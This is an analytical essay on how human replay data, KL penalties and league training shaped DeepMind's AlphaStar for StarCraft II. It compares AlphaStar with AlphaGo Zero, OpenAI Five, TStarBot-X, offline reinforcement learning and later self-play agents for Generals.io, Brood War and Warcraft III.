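However, no experiment isolates this effect. To support the remark, Vinyals and colleagues cite a statement by Dario Wünsch, the professional player who advised the team and co-authored the paper. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and said that with the limited camera it did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. His statement is informed testimony about how the agent felt to play against, but he does not mention the human prior or give a count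 of how often the agent selected units outside its view.

DeepMind's ablations measured ratings and win rates. To test the explanation, DeepMind would have had to train otherwise identical agents with and without the penalty, then compare how often they used the extra abilities. The effect of the starting parameters would need a separate comparison. Agents may also have ignored the abilities because using them won few extra games.

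The KL divergence probably puts the supervised policy first, in which case the penalty does little to stop an action that the supervised policy rarely takes but that greatly helps the agent win. The January agents also trained with a distillation loss, and their bursts of effective actions in battle were still sometimes faster than those of professionals. DeepMind tightened the limit on the rate of actions for the October agents, so imitation alone cannot explain any restraint in their speed.

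Liu argues that the agent benefited from its interface. He calls the camera fake because the agent could still see and control its own units outside it. He also measured how AlphaStar and its opponents spent their actions in the published Protoss games.

| Average in the final Protoss agent's games | AlphaStar | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 200 | 247 |
| Effective actions per minute | 182 | 154 |
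| Share of actions other than moving the camera | 68% | 50% |
| Effective actions per minute other than moving the camera | 124 | 78 |

Effective actions exclude needless repetitions, such as clicking several times on the same unit. By Liu's count, AlphaStar made fewer actions than its opponents but 58% more useful ones, excluding camera movements. At the four-minute mark of one game, a human acted at more than twice AlphaStar's rate but made less than a quarter as many effective actions. Liu also argues that some of the agent's aggressive tactics made sense only because it could defend with near-perfect accuracy.

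About 91% of AlphaStar's actions were effective, compared with 62% of its opponents'. The January agents had copied the human habit of needless clicking, but little of it seems to have been left by October, despite the penalty. One likely reason is the limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, since wasted actions could use up the limit. The interface may also account for part of the difference, because AlphaStar selects units and gives them an order in a single action.

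Liu's figures do not directly contradict the remark about the human prior, because Vinyals and colleagues were writing about selecting and targeting outside the camera's view, and Liu did not count how often the agent did either. An agent that controlled distant units without looking at them would need fewer camera movements, which fits his numbers. But Liu's explanation for the gap is that people often scroll the camera and each scroll counts as an action, while AlphaStar jumps straight to a new place. Vinyals and colleagues' data also show limits to the agent's speed. Its Protoss version averaged 187 effective actions a minute against 165 for humans, but its peak was 587, while the highest human peak was 1,814.

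### Resetting exploiters to the supervised policy

DeepMind returned the exploiters to human play more drastically, by replacing their parameters with those of the supervised policy. This discarded everything they had learned from reinforcement learning and brought their KL divergence from that policy back to zero.

| Type of agent | When DeepMind saved a copy to the league | Chance of a reset after saving |
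|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 billion steps | Never reset |
| Main exploiter | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | 100% |
| League exploiter | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% |

At 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours, so a main exploiter was reset to the supervised policy roughly once a day or more often. A league exploiter saved four copies on average before a reset. Some lasted much longer, since the chance of saving ten copies in a row without a reset was about 6%.

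The resets helped the exploiters find new weaknesses. An exploiter that has perfected one early rush is of little further use to the main agents once they can defend against it. Reinforcement learning could in principle turn the rush specialist into an air specialist, but every intermediate strategy might lose games. The supervised policy can already play both strategies a little, so it is a better starting point for finding a different weakness. The frozen copy of the rush specialist stays in the league, so the main agents continue to play against it.

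A reset removes much of an exploiter's skill, so it would then lose nearly every game against a current main agent and learn little. When an exploiter's chance of winning was below 20%, DeepMind therefore matched it with earlier versions of the main agents. It chose among them with weights proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's probability of winning. An opponent that the exploiter beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, while one that it beats 1% or 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01. The exploiter therefore played mostly opponents near its own level, and faced stronger ones as it improved.

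The frequent restarts also limited what the exploiters could find. A main exploiter had at most about a day to get from the supervised policy to a strategy that beat the main agents, so its attacks probably began as variations on human strategies. This was useful preparation for playing people on Battle.net, but it gave the main agents less practice against strategies that would take much longer to develop from human play.

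## October 2019: What the human-data ablation showed about learning from scratch

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar took its starting parameters, the reference for its KL penalty and its strategy statistics from human games. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each added by training agents with different amounts of human data, including one with none, and rating them against the same opponents.

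### Five agents on one scale

The experiment was much smaller than the league. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and there were no exploiters. Half of an agent's training games were self-play, and the other half were against its past versions, with the hardest ones chosen most often. Reinforcement learning stopped after 10^10 steps, which would take a little over two days at the league's speed of 50,000 steps a second and is about 5% of the training each main agent received. The final AlphaStar agents observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, or about 1,600 times in ten minutes, so 10^10 steps correspond to roughly six million ten-minute games, counting only one player's steps in each.

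| Agent | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 | |
| Supervised agent, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent's parameters | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 | 140 |

The bot that never acts is again rated zero. The agent that learned from scratch ended well below the very easy bot (418), while the agent trained only by imitation was already well above the elite bot (603).

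### From ratings to win rates

The two Elo formulas that Vinyals and colleagues print disagree with each other and with the usual chess formula. For a lead of d points, the printed logistic, the normal curve and the chess formula are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/400}}\qquad\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{400}\right)\qquad\quad \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Stronger side and weaker side | Lead | Printed logistic | Normal curve | Chess formula |
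|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent, agent without human data | 787 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning from human parameters, supervised agent | 84 | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| With the KL penalty, without it | 380 | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| With z, without it | 140 | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Very easy bot, agent without human data | 269 | 66% | 75% | 82% |
| Supervised agent, elite bot | 333 | 70% | 80% | 87% |

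DeepMind probably used the chess formula in practice, and the win rates below follow it. Vinyals and colleagues report that the supervised agent beat the elite bot 87% of the time, exactly the rate the chess formula gives for the agent's lead. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning. The chess formula gives 76% for that lead, the normal curve 69% and the printed logistic 62%.

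The match could still be a coincidence. The supervised agent won 87% of its games before fine-tuning and 96% after it, and the published chart doesn't show which version is rated 936. The win rates between agents in the table are also predictions, because the ratings come from games against a set of test opponents. These predictions are least reliable at the bottom of the scale, where an agent loses almost every game. For example, the rating of 149, taken literally, implies that the agent without human data would score only 70% against a bot that never acts.

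### The penalty's share of the gain

Reinforcement learning that started from the supervised policy but had no KL penalty added just 84 points to imitation alone. With the penalty, the same amount of training added 464 points. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning in this experiment therefore depended on keeping the agent close to the supervised policy during training.

The penalty was also important compared with other parts of AlphaStar. Adding both kinds of exploiter to a small league raised the main agent's rating by 284 points. An agent with all the human data but only a tenth of the usual limit on actions reached a rating of 1,145, higher than the agent with the usual limit but no penalty.

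The penalty cannot raise the highest possible win rate against fixed opponents, because an agent without it could adopt the same policy. The 380 points must come from how training proceeds in a limited time against changing opponents, or from differences between the training and test opponents.

Both explanations are plausible. An agent that trains freely against itself may forget strategies it needs against the test opponents, or it may get better at a style of play that those opponents never use. DeepMind measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture of self-play and past opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues report this measure only for different ways of choosing opponents, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty reduced forgetting.

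The 84-point gain is small enough to be partly luck. Sampling error is only a few points, because each rating rests on 11,000 games, but two training runs with identical settings can end at different levels. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues repeated a small training run four times for OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2. They estimated that results varied by about 2 points on a scale where 8.3 points correspond to an 80% win rate. Two points correspond to a win rate of about 58%, or nearly 60 Elo points. If the StarCraft runs varied as much, free training could have added almost nothing or well over 100 points. The 380-point difference would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

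DeepMind added the components in one order, so the 140 points for z are what it added when the penalty was already active. Without the penalty, z might have added more, because both preserve human strategies. The experiment also didn't include an agent that started from random parameters and trained with the penalty. In the kickstarting experiments, a student that started from random parameters learned much faster with a teacher than without one, so such an agent might have recovered a large part of the 787 points between learning from scratch and imitation.

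### The path through worse play

In Vinyals and colleagues' example of ground and air units, the agent has to play worse for a while before aircraft make it stronger. Some invented numbers illustrate why reinforcement learning may never get through this period.

Suppose an agent needs to play 2,000 games with aircraft before its air play becomes better than its ground play. It plays 1,000 games between updates and at first uses aircraft in 10% of them. Because it loses most of these games, each update halves that share. The agent plays 100 games with aircraft, then 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. If a penalty keeps the share at 5%, the agent plays 50 such games per update and completes its practice after 40 updates, or 40,000 games. An agent that starts from the supervised policy also needs less practice.

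The agent in this example is already competent on the ground. DeepMind's from-scratch agent rated below the very easy bot, so it probably got stuck much earlier. The same obstacle exists at that level. If an agent that has learned to attack with its first workers keeps them at home to build an economy, it will lose to copies of itself that still attack. It has to learn to defend before a larger economy helps it win. Vinyals and colleagues do not describe how their from-scratch agent played, so we can only guess which obstacle stopped it.

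Long sequences are a separate difficulty. Take a build order of 20 items, the length that z records, and suppose that an untrained agent chooses among ten possible items at each step. This is generous, since AlphaStar has several hundred types of action. The chance of completing the build order in one game is

$$0.1^{20}=10^{-20}$$

In six million games, the chance of seeing it even once is about one in 17 trillion. A policy copied from people might choose the right next item 70% of the time, because the earlier items indicate which plan the player is following. Its chance is

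$$0.7^{20}\approx 0.0008$$

or one game in about 1,250, which comes to nearly 4,800 examples in six million games. If z specifies the build order and raises the probability of each correct choice to 95%, the agent completes it in 36% of games.

The calculation exaggerates the problem because a strategy rarely depends on one exact build order. But even if a trillion orders worked equally well, an untrained agent would find one only once in 100 million games. A more serious flaw is that the calculation ignores learning in stages. If each correct item made the agent slightly more likely to win, training could reinforce the first item, then the second, and so on. At ten attempts per item, the agent would need about 200 attempts instead of 10^20. The difficulty of exploration therefore depends mostly on whether the intermediate steps bring any reward. In StarCraft, they often bring none or make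 the agent weaker for a while.

### How much the test favoured human data

DeepMind rated the agents against 57 opponents. Seventeen were the validation agents, which trained to follow hand-picked human strategies. The other 40 were the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that the full league had saved for Protoss. All 40 had started from the supervised policy and trained with the penalty. Some had also trained for longer than the agents being rated. The league saved a main agent every two billion steps, so the twentieth had trained for about four times the experiment's whole budget.

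The ratings therefore measure strength against opponents that play somewhat like people. This suits a program meant for Battle.net, but it favours agents trained with the KL penalty. They trained against copies of themselves, which the penalty also kept close to human play, so they had practised against the kind of opponent they met in the test. Some of the 380 points could reflect this similarity between training and test opponents.

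It is much less likely to explain the rating of 149. The very easy bot follows handwritten rules and had no such practice, yet it did better against the same opponents. An agent with a strong but unfamiliar style should also have had an advantage against some of these opponents, because they had never trained against anything like it.

The limited budget leaves more room for doubt. The published result is a single rating at the end of training, without a learning curve, so the scratch agent may still have been improving. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days. After three hours, according to Silver and colleagues, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. A network trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. An experiment that stopped at 5% of the three days, which is less than four hours, would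 therefore have made human data look essential in Go as well.

The scratch agent may also have done worse because DeepMind chose AlphaStar's network by its results in imitation learning. A different network might have learned better from rewards alone. Silver had said in January that an early self-play agent beat the built-in bots, which an agent rated at 149 would rarely do. The result of learning from scratch therefore seems to depend a good deal on the setup.

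Vinyals and colleagues do not report training from scratch at the scale of the full league, which ran for 44 days and included exploiters. Such a run would have needed a different way to reset the exploiters, because AlphaStar reset them to the supervised policy. Resetting them to random parameters would have left them about a day to learn the whole game.

The paper's conclusion that human data was critical for good performance is well supported for AlphaStar's method and a budget of 10^10 steps. Its introduction goes further and calls discovering new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods". The ablation is consistent with this, but two days of training is too short to establish it.

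### AlphaGo Zero and search

The first versions of AlphaGo learned the board game Go from human games before improving through self-play, much as AlphaStar later did with StarCraft II. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a version that started from completely random play. After three days, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same general method but also human data and hand-designed inputs.

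AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, about as many as the StarCraft agent's budget allowed, so the number of games does not explain why only AlphaGo Zero succeeded. AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game because it searched ahead before every move.

The search simulated 1,600 continuations. It used the network's move probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the network's predictions to judge the positions they led to. It then produced new probabilities, with more weight on the moves that had turned out well. Training adjusted the network to match these improved probabilities and to predict the winner. For a single position, the loss was

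$$\ell=(w-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\ln p(a)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where w is the result of the game, v is the predicted result, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and the last term discourages large parameters θ.

The middle term is a cross-entropy, the same kind of term that kickstarting uses to pull a student toward its teacher. AlphaGo Zero therefore also had a teacher that gave it a full set of probabilities at every decision. Its teacher was its own search, which became stronger as the network improved, whereas AlphaStar's supervised policy stayed frozen at the level of a decent amateur. AlphaGo Zero may have been able to do without human games because its search gave it detailed feedback, so it didn't have to work out from the final result alone which moves were good.

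Search is much harder in StarCraft than in Go. A Go program sees the whole board, knows exactly what each move does and chooses among about 250 moves. A StarCraft program would have to simulate hidden enemy units and choose among 10^26 actions in real time. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar avoids the difficulties of search with imperfect models of a game.

Go also gives a beginner more to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's training scored every game as a win or a loss, even when both sides played at random. In StarCraft, two players who have not learned to attack may never finish a game, and some 2017 agents learned only to play for a tie. Forgetting was also less of a problem in Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the cycles that had affected other self-play systems.

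### OpenAI Five's rewards, scripts and scale

Dota 2 is closer to StarCraft. Two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy the main building in the enemy's base. Players see only part of the map, and a game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for OpenAI Five. The program used no search and learned by self-play, playing a fifth of its games against past versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

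Berner and colleagues used no recordings of human play, except that when they randomised the items heroes bought during training, they drew some from the purchases people usually make. Human knowledge also entered the system through a detailed reward function, which the team wrote at the start of the project based on its members' familiarity with the game. Heroes earned reward for gaining gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying buildings, and lost some for dying. Destroying a barracks earned 6 points and winning earned 5, but every reward except the one for winning shrank as a game went on.

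These rewards help with the 20-step build order because an agent rewarded for intermediate steps can learn them one at a time. Berner and colleagues tested how much the rewards mattered by training a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly but reached a rating of 155, compared with 100 for a scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. An agent can therefore make progress in a long game with a reward only at the end. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) later achieved superhuman play in a simpler strategy game with the same kind of reward.

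Even the agent without the extra rewards had help that AlphaStar's scratch agent lacked. Handwritten scripts determined which items the heroes bought and in what order they improved their abilities. Berner and colleagues compare this with AlphaStar, which used statistics from human replays for similar decisions, such as its build order. OpenAI and DeepMind thus both used human knowledge for long-term plans of this kind.

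OpenAI's team also ran into the problem that an agent may have to play worse before it can play better. When the team gave the agent control of an action that a script had handled before, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations in which it helped. The same problem arose with Roshan, a powerful neutral creature. Early agents could not kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. The team solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game. When its health was low, even a weak agent could kill it and discover the benefit. Randomizing Roshan's health makes the intermediate steps easier, whereas AlphaStar's human data gives the agent examples from people who have already got past them.

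OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The limit on heroes was probably not decisive, since training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. Excluding the items removed some of the unit control that makes StarCraft's action space so large. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step.

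OpenAI Five trained for 180 days over ten months. Once the design was final, a second agent, Rerun, started again from random parameters, and after two months it won more than 98% of games against the original. Judging by the number and size of its updates, Rerun processed about 1.8 trillion time steps, each with a decision for all five heroes. That is about 175 times as many steps as DeepMind's scratch agent processed and nine times as many as a main agent in the full league.

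OpenAI Five's results also bear on DeepMind's other reason for using human data, which was to prepare agents for human opponents. OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although its opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. Training against human-like opponents is therefore not always necessary for beating people. OpenAI had varied the heroes, their items and their starting strength between training games to prepare the program for unfamiliar strategies.

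## 2020 to 2026: Later strategy-game agents with more human data, less or none

AlphaStar's training was too expensive for most other researchers to repeat. Those who built on it used smaller leagues, trained agents on replays without playing new games, or moved to other strategy games. Most of their comparisons change several things at once, but they help show what AlphaStar needed human games for and what it could have got in other ways.

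### Reweighting human replays in TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X's supervised agent on 309,571 replays of Zerg against Zerg, each with at least one player above 3,500 MMR. AlphaStar's 971,000 replays covered every pairing of races. If the races are equally popular, about one in nine of those games was Zerg against Zerg, so TStarBot-X probably had more examples of the matchup it played.

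Even so, plain imitation worked poorly, and the agent beat the elite bot in only 68% of games. Han and colleagues raised this to 85% with importance sampling, which changed how much each kind of action counted in training. They do not explain the gain. One possible reason is that routine orders fill most of a replay, while the order for a building that unlocks a new unit may appear only once.

Importance sampling gives each action a weight. Doing nothing has a weight of 0.2, and the general-purpose right-click command has a weight of 0.25. If an action appears less than once per replay on average, its weight is the number of replays divided by the number of times it appears, up to a limit of 10. For example, an upgrade that players research in one game out of five has a weight of 5.

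Ordinary imitation has the lowest loss when the policy reproduces the human proportions h(a | s). With the weights, the lowest loss is at

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{w(a)\,h(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}w(a')\,h(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose in some situation 60% of players right-click, with a weight of 0.25, 39% give other common orders, with a weight of 1, and 1% start a rare building, with a weight of 10. The weighted shares are 0.15, 0.39 and 0.10, so the policy starts the building about 16% of the time (0.10/0.64). It no longer models human play accurately, but it plays better, probably because an unnecessary building wastes some money while a missing one can rule out a whole strategy. After some fine-tuning on expert games, this policy was also the reference for TStarBot-X's KL penalty, so the penalty kept the agent near an adjusted version of human play.

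Han and colleagues also wrote six rules by hand, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. Without them, the agents spent a long time discovering simple facts about the game that people learn from the instructions. An extra KL term pulled the main agent toward a rule's action whenever that rule applied. The agent then took these actions more often and became slightly stronger.

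### Separate starting agents for separate strategies

In Han and colleagues' copy of AlphaStar's league, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks. To restore variety, they fine-tuned six agents on six overlapping subsets of replays. Three subsets each featured a unit (Hydralisks, Lurkers or Mutalisks), and the other three featured tunnels for moving armies, an upgrade that lets Roaches move underground, and an attack with workers. The six agents built clearly different armies in 100 test games each against the elite bot.

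Justesen and colleagues had trained separate policies on small groups of replays, and those policies played badly. Tencent's specialists started from an agent that could already play the general game, so the small subsets of replays only had to change its style. Each specialist then trained as an exploiter, with a KL penalty toward its own starting policy that was weighted more heavily than for other agents. For the Lurker specialist, the penalty favoured the habits of players who use Lurkers, while reinforcement learning improved the specialist's use of Lurkers.

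In week-long test leagues with equal computing power, the league with these specialists produced clearly stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's league, and its exploiters used many more kinds of units. But people chose the six strategies, so the method depends on knowing which strategies are worth preserving.

After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players. This is weaker evidence of strength than AlphaStar's ladder rating because the two Master players, who together lost 24 of those games, normally played other races, and the agent had no camera restriction.

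Han and colleagues also counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people. The Zerg agent built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens in all its games against other Zerg players. These games are few, and the agent played them without an assigned z, but they suggest that training with human build orders and a KL penalty did not make the agent vary its army much when it was free to choose.

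### A KL penalty toward the agent's own past

Like AlphaStar's loss, TStarBot-X's penalized divergence from the supervised policy. Han and colleagues argue that this penalty suited AlphaStar better because its supervised agent was stronger. TStarBot-X's supervised agent lost a good share of games to Platinum players, one tier below the level AlphaStar's had reached, and they write that keeping the main agent close to such a weak player kept it from improving efficiently.

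They did not test this by removing the penalty. Instead, they added a second one:

$$L_{\text{DAPO}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

DAPO stands for divergence-augmented policy optimization. Here π_t is the learning policy and π_{t−1} is a frozen copy of it from about 12 hours earlier. Newer copies replace π_{t−1} as the agent improves, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes without tying it permanently to human play. The four-minute limit in TStarBot-X's training applied to this second penalty.

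Han and colleagues switched on a KL penalty whose reference was not a human policy for the last 15 days of the main run, and the agents' ratings began to rise much faster. The week-long leagues also improved when they included this penalty. In AlphaStar's ablation, the KL penalty added 380 Elo points, but DeepMind compared a penalty toward human play with no penalty. Some of the gain may therefore have come from steadier training rather than from the reference being human.

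### Learning from replays alone

Mathieu and colleagues tested how strong an agent can become by learning only from human games. In this approach, called offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and their results. It may play new games to measure its strength, but it doesn't learn from them. The dataset contained 1.4 million games on ten maps, totaling more than 30 years of play.

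The offline actor-critic agent starts from the imitation policy and uses a value function that predicts the results of the human games. Suppose a player opens a new base at a good moment, the predicted result rises from −0.2 to −0.1, and the player later loses. Training still makes that action more likely, whereas fine-tuning only on winning games would discard the whole game. The method changes only the action type and the delay, and leaves units and targets to the imitation policy.

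| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the strongest fair bot |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest bot that does not cheat | 1,000 | 50% |
| AlphaStar's supervised agent, one network for all races | 1,171 | 75% |
| New imitation agent | 1,380 | 88% |
| New imitation agent, fine-tuned on expert wins | 1,485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 98% |
| Offline actor-critic with a further correction | 1,563 | 97% |
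| Imitation and a value function, with search during play | 1,578 | 95% |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

The best offline agent gained 198 points over imitation, but only 93 over imitation with fine-tuning. It ended close to AlphaStar's fine-tuned supervised agents, which scored 1,545 on this scale. The final AlphaStar was almost 1,400 points higher, but it had separate networks for each race and used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the gap does not reflect new games alone. Still, learning from the results of human games brought far less improvement than AlphaStar got from playing.

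More replays would probably not have closed the gap, since training on a tenth of the replays gave nearly the same win rate as training on all of them. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the result of a game is also a poor guide to skill, because the winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. They trained an imitation agent with an input for whether each player had won, then set that input to a win during play. This made no noticeable difference.

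Training worked only when the policy stayed close to the human data. When the value function learned to predict the results of the policy being trained instead of those of human players, the win rate rose and then fell, while the policy moved further from the imitation policy. With the value function fixed on human results, the win rate stayed high. Using search during training was even worse, because the policy collapsed onto a few actions with overestimated values.

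An agent that plays new games can correct such mistakes. If it wrongly expects to win by attacking with all its workers, it tries the attack, loses, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't test the attack, and the replays contain few examples of it, so the agent's estimate can stay wrong while training makes the attack more and more likely. Human data therefore determines where the agent's predictions are reliable, whereas in AlphaStar's league it served to preserve variety. Mathieu and colleagues kept their agents close to the human data through the starting parameters and the fixed value function, without AlphaStar's KL penalty.

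Search during play was safe because it only compared actions that the imitation policy proposed. The agent gained 153 points with search over the same agent without it, so search can provide some of its benefit in StarCraft II despite the obstacles that DeepMind avoided in 2019.

### A small comparison of penalised and unpenalised training

Opanowicz trained agents on a single PC, using about 18,000 replays from one map. After imitation learning, the agents played Protoss against the built-in bots, with rewards for winning, destroying enemy units and buildings, and collecting resources. He tried three ways to keep reinforcement learning stable.

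The first version had no KL penalty but continued to train the network on human replays between its own games. The other two penalised the KL divergence from the supervised policy, a frozen network, but handled that network's memory differently. In the second, the frozen network received the learning network's memory, which it had not been trained to use. In the third, which trained most steadily, the frozen network followed each game from the beginning and kept its own memory.

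| Agent | Wins in 300 games against Easy bots | Against Medium bots | Against Hard bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent | 190 | 60 | 5 |
| No KL penalty, continued imitation | 286 | 151 | 44 |
| KL penalty, learning network's memory | 286 | 168 | 28 |
| KL penalty, frozen network's own memory | 294 | 192 | 12 |

Opanowicz writes that the agent without the penalty developed the most unusual strategy of the three, presumably because nothing kept it near the supervised policy. It built several basic barracks, produced about ten cheap infantry units and attacked in repeated waves. The two penalised agents built more workers, bases, aircraft and defensive buildings. The unpenalised agent did worst of the three against Medium bots but best against Hard ones.

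The lack of a penalty is only one possible cause. The unpenalised agent trained properly only against Easy bots, while the others faced a mixture of Easy and Medium. It also discounted future rewards more heavily, by a factor of 0.995 per decision instead of 0.999. A win 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.7% of its full value at that rate, instead of 37%, which strongly favours quick attacks. The agent also kept learning from replays, so human play still influenced it. The result agrees with Vinyals's remark that human data kept AlphaStar's agents from being drawn to early attacks, but it is weak evidence for it. The strategy was already familiar to StarCraft players, who would call it a rush.

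### Whether human data discourages new strategies

*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* criticizes AlphaStar for relying on human data in three ways, arguing that so much human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022) write that AlphaStar created no tactics beyond those players already had, and they blame its use of human knowledge.

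The lack of new tactics could have other causes. Players had been refining StarCraft II strategies for nine years by 2019, so a strong agent might rediscover most of the good ones even without human data. Finding out what human data prevents would require training a comparably strong agent without it. The mini-AlphaStar project could not do this because its agents' final performance was, in its developers' words, "not ideal". DeepMind's agent trained without human data was too weak for its strategies to be of much interest.

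The claim is also somewhat too strong. The January 2019 agents built extra workers, which was a change in economic management rather than a new battle tactic, but it shows that starting from human replays and applying a KL penalty did not confine the agents to common human practice.

For their own agent, Liu and colleagues extracted common action sequences from expert human games and used reinforcement learning to train the agent to choose among them. On small maps, it beat the three cheating bots in 94% to 97% of games. Choosing whole sequences means fewer decisions, which makes exploration easier, but it limits the agent to sequences that experts used. AlphaStar's penalty is less restrictive because it discourages unusual actions without ruling them out.

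### Generals.io with and without human games

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Generals.io, a much simpler strategy game. Two players, mostly hidden from each other, spread their armies across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells until one captures the other's base, called the general. The game has only one kind of unit and no technology to research.

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes Matej Straka and Martin Schmid's first agent, which learned from 16,320 human games and then from self-play. Imitation alone put it among the top 150 players on the public ladder. After self-play, it beat the imitation agent in 68.8% of games, but it attacked almost constantly, and experienced players could defend and win. The training objective in Straka's later account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, has no penalty for moving away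 from the imitation policy. Starting from human play was therefore not enough to preserve more patient strategies. Extra rewards for holding more land, troops and castles than the opponent made the agent more balanced. These rewards and a pool of past opponents took it into the top 25.

Straka and colleagues trained the second agent from random parameters, without imitation. It played only against its current self instead of a pool, and learned only from wins and losses, without the extra rewards. The obstacle, as in StarCraft II, was that a random agent hardly ever wins. In a normal game the generals are at least 17 steps apart. An army moving in a random direction each turn has a 1 in 64 chance of following a given three-step path, but only about a 1 in 17 billion chance of following a given 17-step path.

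Straka and colleagues therefore began with generals only two to six steps apart. They increased the distance each time the agent won at least 60% of test games against a randomly moving opponent, until the distance reached the normal range. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 20 games against the first agent.

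Besides training without human games, the second agent had a new network and a simulator about 10,000 times faster, and it trained on 260 billion steps, compared with 143 million for the first. Straka thinks the first agent needed human games only to make up for a lack of experience, and that the faster simulator made them unnecessary. The comparison supports this explanation, but it does not show whether human games would have made the second agent learn faster or play differently.

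The team also tried replacing the entropy bonus with penalties for deviating from simple handwritten policies, but this brought no improvement. Training remained stable without a KL penalty for deviating from the agent's previous version, so the benefit Han and colleagues saw from such a penalty may depend on the game or the rest of the training method. The Generals.io agent's algorithm already restrains updates in another way, by limiting how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective in each update.

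### Self-play agents for StarCraft: Brood War and Warcraft III

Pluto, from July 2026, plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. A single neural network trained by self-play controls everything from the economy to individual units, for all three races and without scripted play, according to the developer's project page, *Pluto*. The page doesn't mention human replays, but it doesn't describe the training in enough detail to rule out an imitation stage. It also gives no rating or win rate, so Pluto's strength is unknown.

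Pluto's openings come from a list of named builds. Before each game, a simple algorithm called a bandit chooses one based on Pluto's past wins and losses against the same opponent. If one build has won eight of ten games and another two of ten, the bandit usually picks the first but occasionally tries others in case they work better. Justesen and colleagues used the same idea to switch strategies between games. Users can edit the win and loss counts to steer the choice.

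Like AlphaStar's z, the list lets one network play several assigned strategies. Vinyals and colleagues derived z from human replays, but the origin of Pluto's builds is unclear. The developer may have written down openings that players already knew, or named ones that emerged during training. In the first case, human knowledge would still determine which strategies Pluto practises, even if it never trained on a human game. In either case, the variety between its games depends partly on a mechanism outside the network, so it is not evidence that self-play alone preserves many strategies.

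The Warcraft III agent's only published win rate is against a bot. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports on an October 18, 2026 post by the Reddit user ToraxXx. The agent won 90% of its games against the game's "insane" bot, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. It trained on one desktop computer, without human games or handwritten strategies, and received numbers such as unit positions and health instead of images.

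Although Voss calls the method self-play, the training also used the built-in bot as an opponent. The program kept adjusting the bot's income so that the agent won about half its games and had a steady supply of both wins and losses to learn from. AlphaStar's league similarly matched weak exploiters with opponents near their own level. The agent therefore practised against the kind of opponent it later faced in the test. It may have learned weaknesses of that bot that human players don't have, so the 90% result is weak evidence of how it would do against people.

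### How far the 2019 conclusion still holds

DeepMind's claim that naive self-play could not discover new strategies was about StarCraft, so neither Generals.io nor Warcraft III tests it directly. The Generals.io agent chooses among at most 4,761 combinations of cell and move, while StarCraft II has 10^26 possible actions. The agent also never has to construct a series of buildings to unlock a better unit. Its success still shows that hidden information, long games and a reward only at the end do not by themselves make human data necessary.

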